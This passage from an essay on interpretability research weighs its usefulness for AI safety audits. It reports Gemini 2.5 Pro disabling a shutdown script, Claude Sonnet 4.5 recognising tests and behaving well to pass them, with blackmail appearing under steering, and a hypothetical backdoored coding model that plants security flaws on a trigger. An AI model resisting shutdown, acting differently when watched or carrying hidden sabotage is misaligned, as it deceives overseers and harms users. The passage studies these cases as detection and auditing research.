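Researchers can also intervene during training. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. They couldn't remove the cue from the data, so they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations while the model trained. The method helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more generally. It needed directions that covered enough of each unwanted concept to change the result of training, but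 not a full account of the model. If the model also represented the concept in other directions, it might still learn the cue.

### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

When we use an explanation to predict what a model will do on new inputs, we rely on the parts of the explanation that are supposed to stay the same. Because Gao and colleagues knew how their sparse model's circuit worked, they could predict that the model would miscount brackets in long lists. An explanation that only matched the model's answers on short lists would have given them no reason to expect this error.

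Explanations often fail when the inputs change. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two cases. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

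Some predictions don't need internal evidence. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They predicted that stating the priority clearly would stop the behaviour, and when they stated it, the model always complied. This is good evidence about that situation, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it had a stronger reason to avoid shutdown.

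### Certifying that something harmful is absent

Showing that a model will *never* do something is much harder. Suppose developers want to know whether a coding model ever inserts security flaws on purpose. Their explanation of how it writes code correctly predicts its behaviour on 99,000 of 100,000 test prompts. But the model inserts a flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, as 200 of the prompts do, and all 200 are among the 1,000 that the explanation gets wrong.

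A second model might have no hidden behaviour, yet the same explanation could also score 99% on it, failing only for harmless reasons such as unusual formatting. The developers couldn't tell from the score which model is safe. Raising the score to 99.7% wouldn't help, because the 300 prompts the explanation still got wrong could include all 200 with flaws.

Here the developers could read through the 1,000 failures and might well notice the flaws. But suppose the company comes up only once in a million prompts. The chance that a random sample of 100,000 prompts misses it completely is

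(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 90%

An explanation could match a model on every prompt in a sample even if the model inserted a flaw about once in every million prompts. If people sent that model a billion prompts a day, it would insert about a thousand flaws a day.

Explained variance and the usual faithfulness scores are averages, so a high score can't rule out a rare behaviour. To certify that a behaviour is absent, developers have to account for everything in the model that could produce it, or prove a limit on what the unexplained part could do in the worst case. Compact proofs provide such a limit, but so far they work only for very small networks.

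A more achievable aim is to measure an explanation's error on each input while the model is in use and treat a large error as a warning. This could catch the company prompts without anyone knowing about them in advance. But a harmful behaviour might depend on only a small change in the activations, and then the error would look normal.

### Audits before release

Developers test new models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, but models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour after release, which gives developers more reason to examine the model's internals.

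Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the rate dropped because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction related to this awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

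The team didn't need to understand much of the model to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The 8% is harder to interpret, because steering can damage a model and some of the misbehaviour may be a side effect. The model's words aren't a reliable check on whether the steering worked, since several directions stopped it from mentioning tests without leading it to the blackmail that appeared with others. The researchers also couldn't choose the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, because that would have decided the result in advance. Google DeepMind regards verifying that the steering worked as a core difficulty of such work.

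Steering with random directions of the same strength is a useful control. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the damage from steering would explain the increase. Even if the control ruled that out, the 8% would show that the original 0% was misleading, but it wouldn't be a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness and the test scenarios were still artificial.

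Lindsey's team also helped to audit Claude Opus 4.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, researchers at Google DeepMind relied on a simpler source, transcripts from the model's training, which can show only what a model writes down. They found that the model showed some awareness of being tested and signs of frustration, such as the remark "My trust in reality is fading".

*Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They are meant to make the internal evidence easier to use, since an auditor could in principle ask one what the other model is hiding. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the publicly released oracles for the Qwen3 models in 2026. The oracles often gave answers too vague to be shown wrong, and when pressed for details, they confidently gave made-up ones.

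Many apparent successes had a simple explanation. Oracles learn mostly by predicting the words near a given activation, so they can often answer by paraphrasing the nearby text. The researchers therefore devised three tasks in which this wouldn't help:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
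- A model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning.
- A logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, and the oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

The oracles did no better than chance, or barely better, on all three. They can also answer from their own general knowledge, as they mostly did when the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor.

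Activation oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. For example, they could detect that someone had subtly steered a model before the steering showed in its text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes the oracles' limitations as fixable. It recommends asking every question a second time without the activations. If the answer is just as good, it didn't come from the model under study. Testing SAEs on random networks serves the same purpose.

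### Is usefulness the right standard?

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs, but couldn't say how small the error had to be or what a smaller one would make possible. Because of this experience, it now recommends that researchers choose a measurable *proxy task* related to a real goal and try the simplest methods first. It would also judge ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by what they help people do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly proposes judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team's work, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

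This standard makes sense for steering, where the only aim is to succeed at the task. It is harder to apply to hidden behaviours, because nobody can measure success at finding something they don't know about. Researchers can plant a secret goal in a model and test whether auditors who don't know the goal can discover it. Google DeepMind recommends such exercises, and SAEs have helped in them. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

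Critics of the pragmatic approach therefore ask why success on a proxy should carry over to new conditions. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision*, which largely supports the approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the further the proxy may drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every carefully planned deception.

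Knowing *why* a method works would help here. If we knew that the lie detector responded to admissions, we could predict where it would fail. Leo Gao makes a broader case for such knowledge in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that full understanding remains a reasonable goal and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that ambitious interpretability could one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what comparable benefit pragmatic interpretability could offer.

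Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also disagreed about how science advances. One doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, and feared that demanding results within ten years would discourage important work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since a field can pursue long-term research while using short-term tasks to check its methods, but it would still have to decide how much of each to fund.

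A critique in AI Frontiers argues that mechanistic explanation is probably not feasible at all. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp seems unlikely to capture them. A shorter explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The critique also cites a poor track record. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influence a classifier's output, but one popular kind hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers.

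The point about unusual cases is strong, as the coding model shows. But the argument from size applies mainly to explanations of everything a model does. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter, and software can check details that no person could keep track of. Interpretability's track record is also better than the critique suggests. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical gains, including a better image classifier in 2013 and improvements to language-model architectures that came from studying attention heads.

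AI Frontiers favors working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives this approach some support, because a simple steering direction worked at least as well as an SAE. But researchers choose these directions, too, because they fit the examples and have the desired effects. A direction for honesty might work on every test and still miss a lie that the model tells only in rare circumstances.
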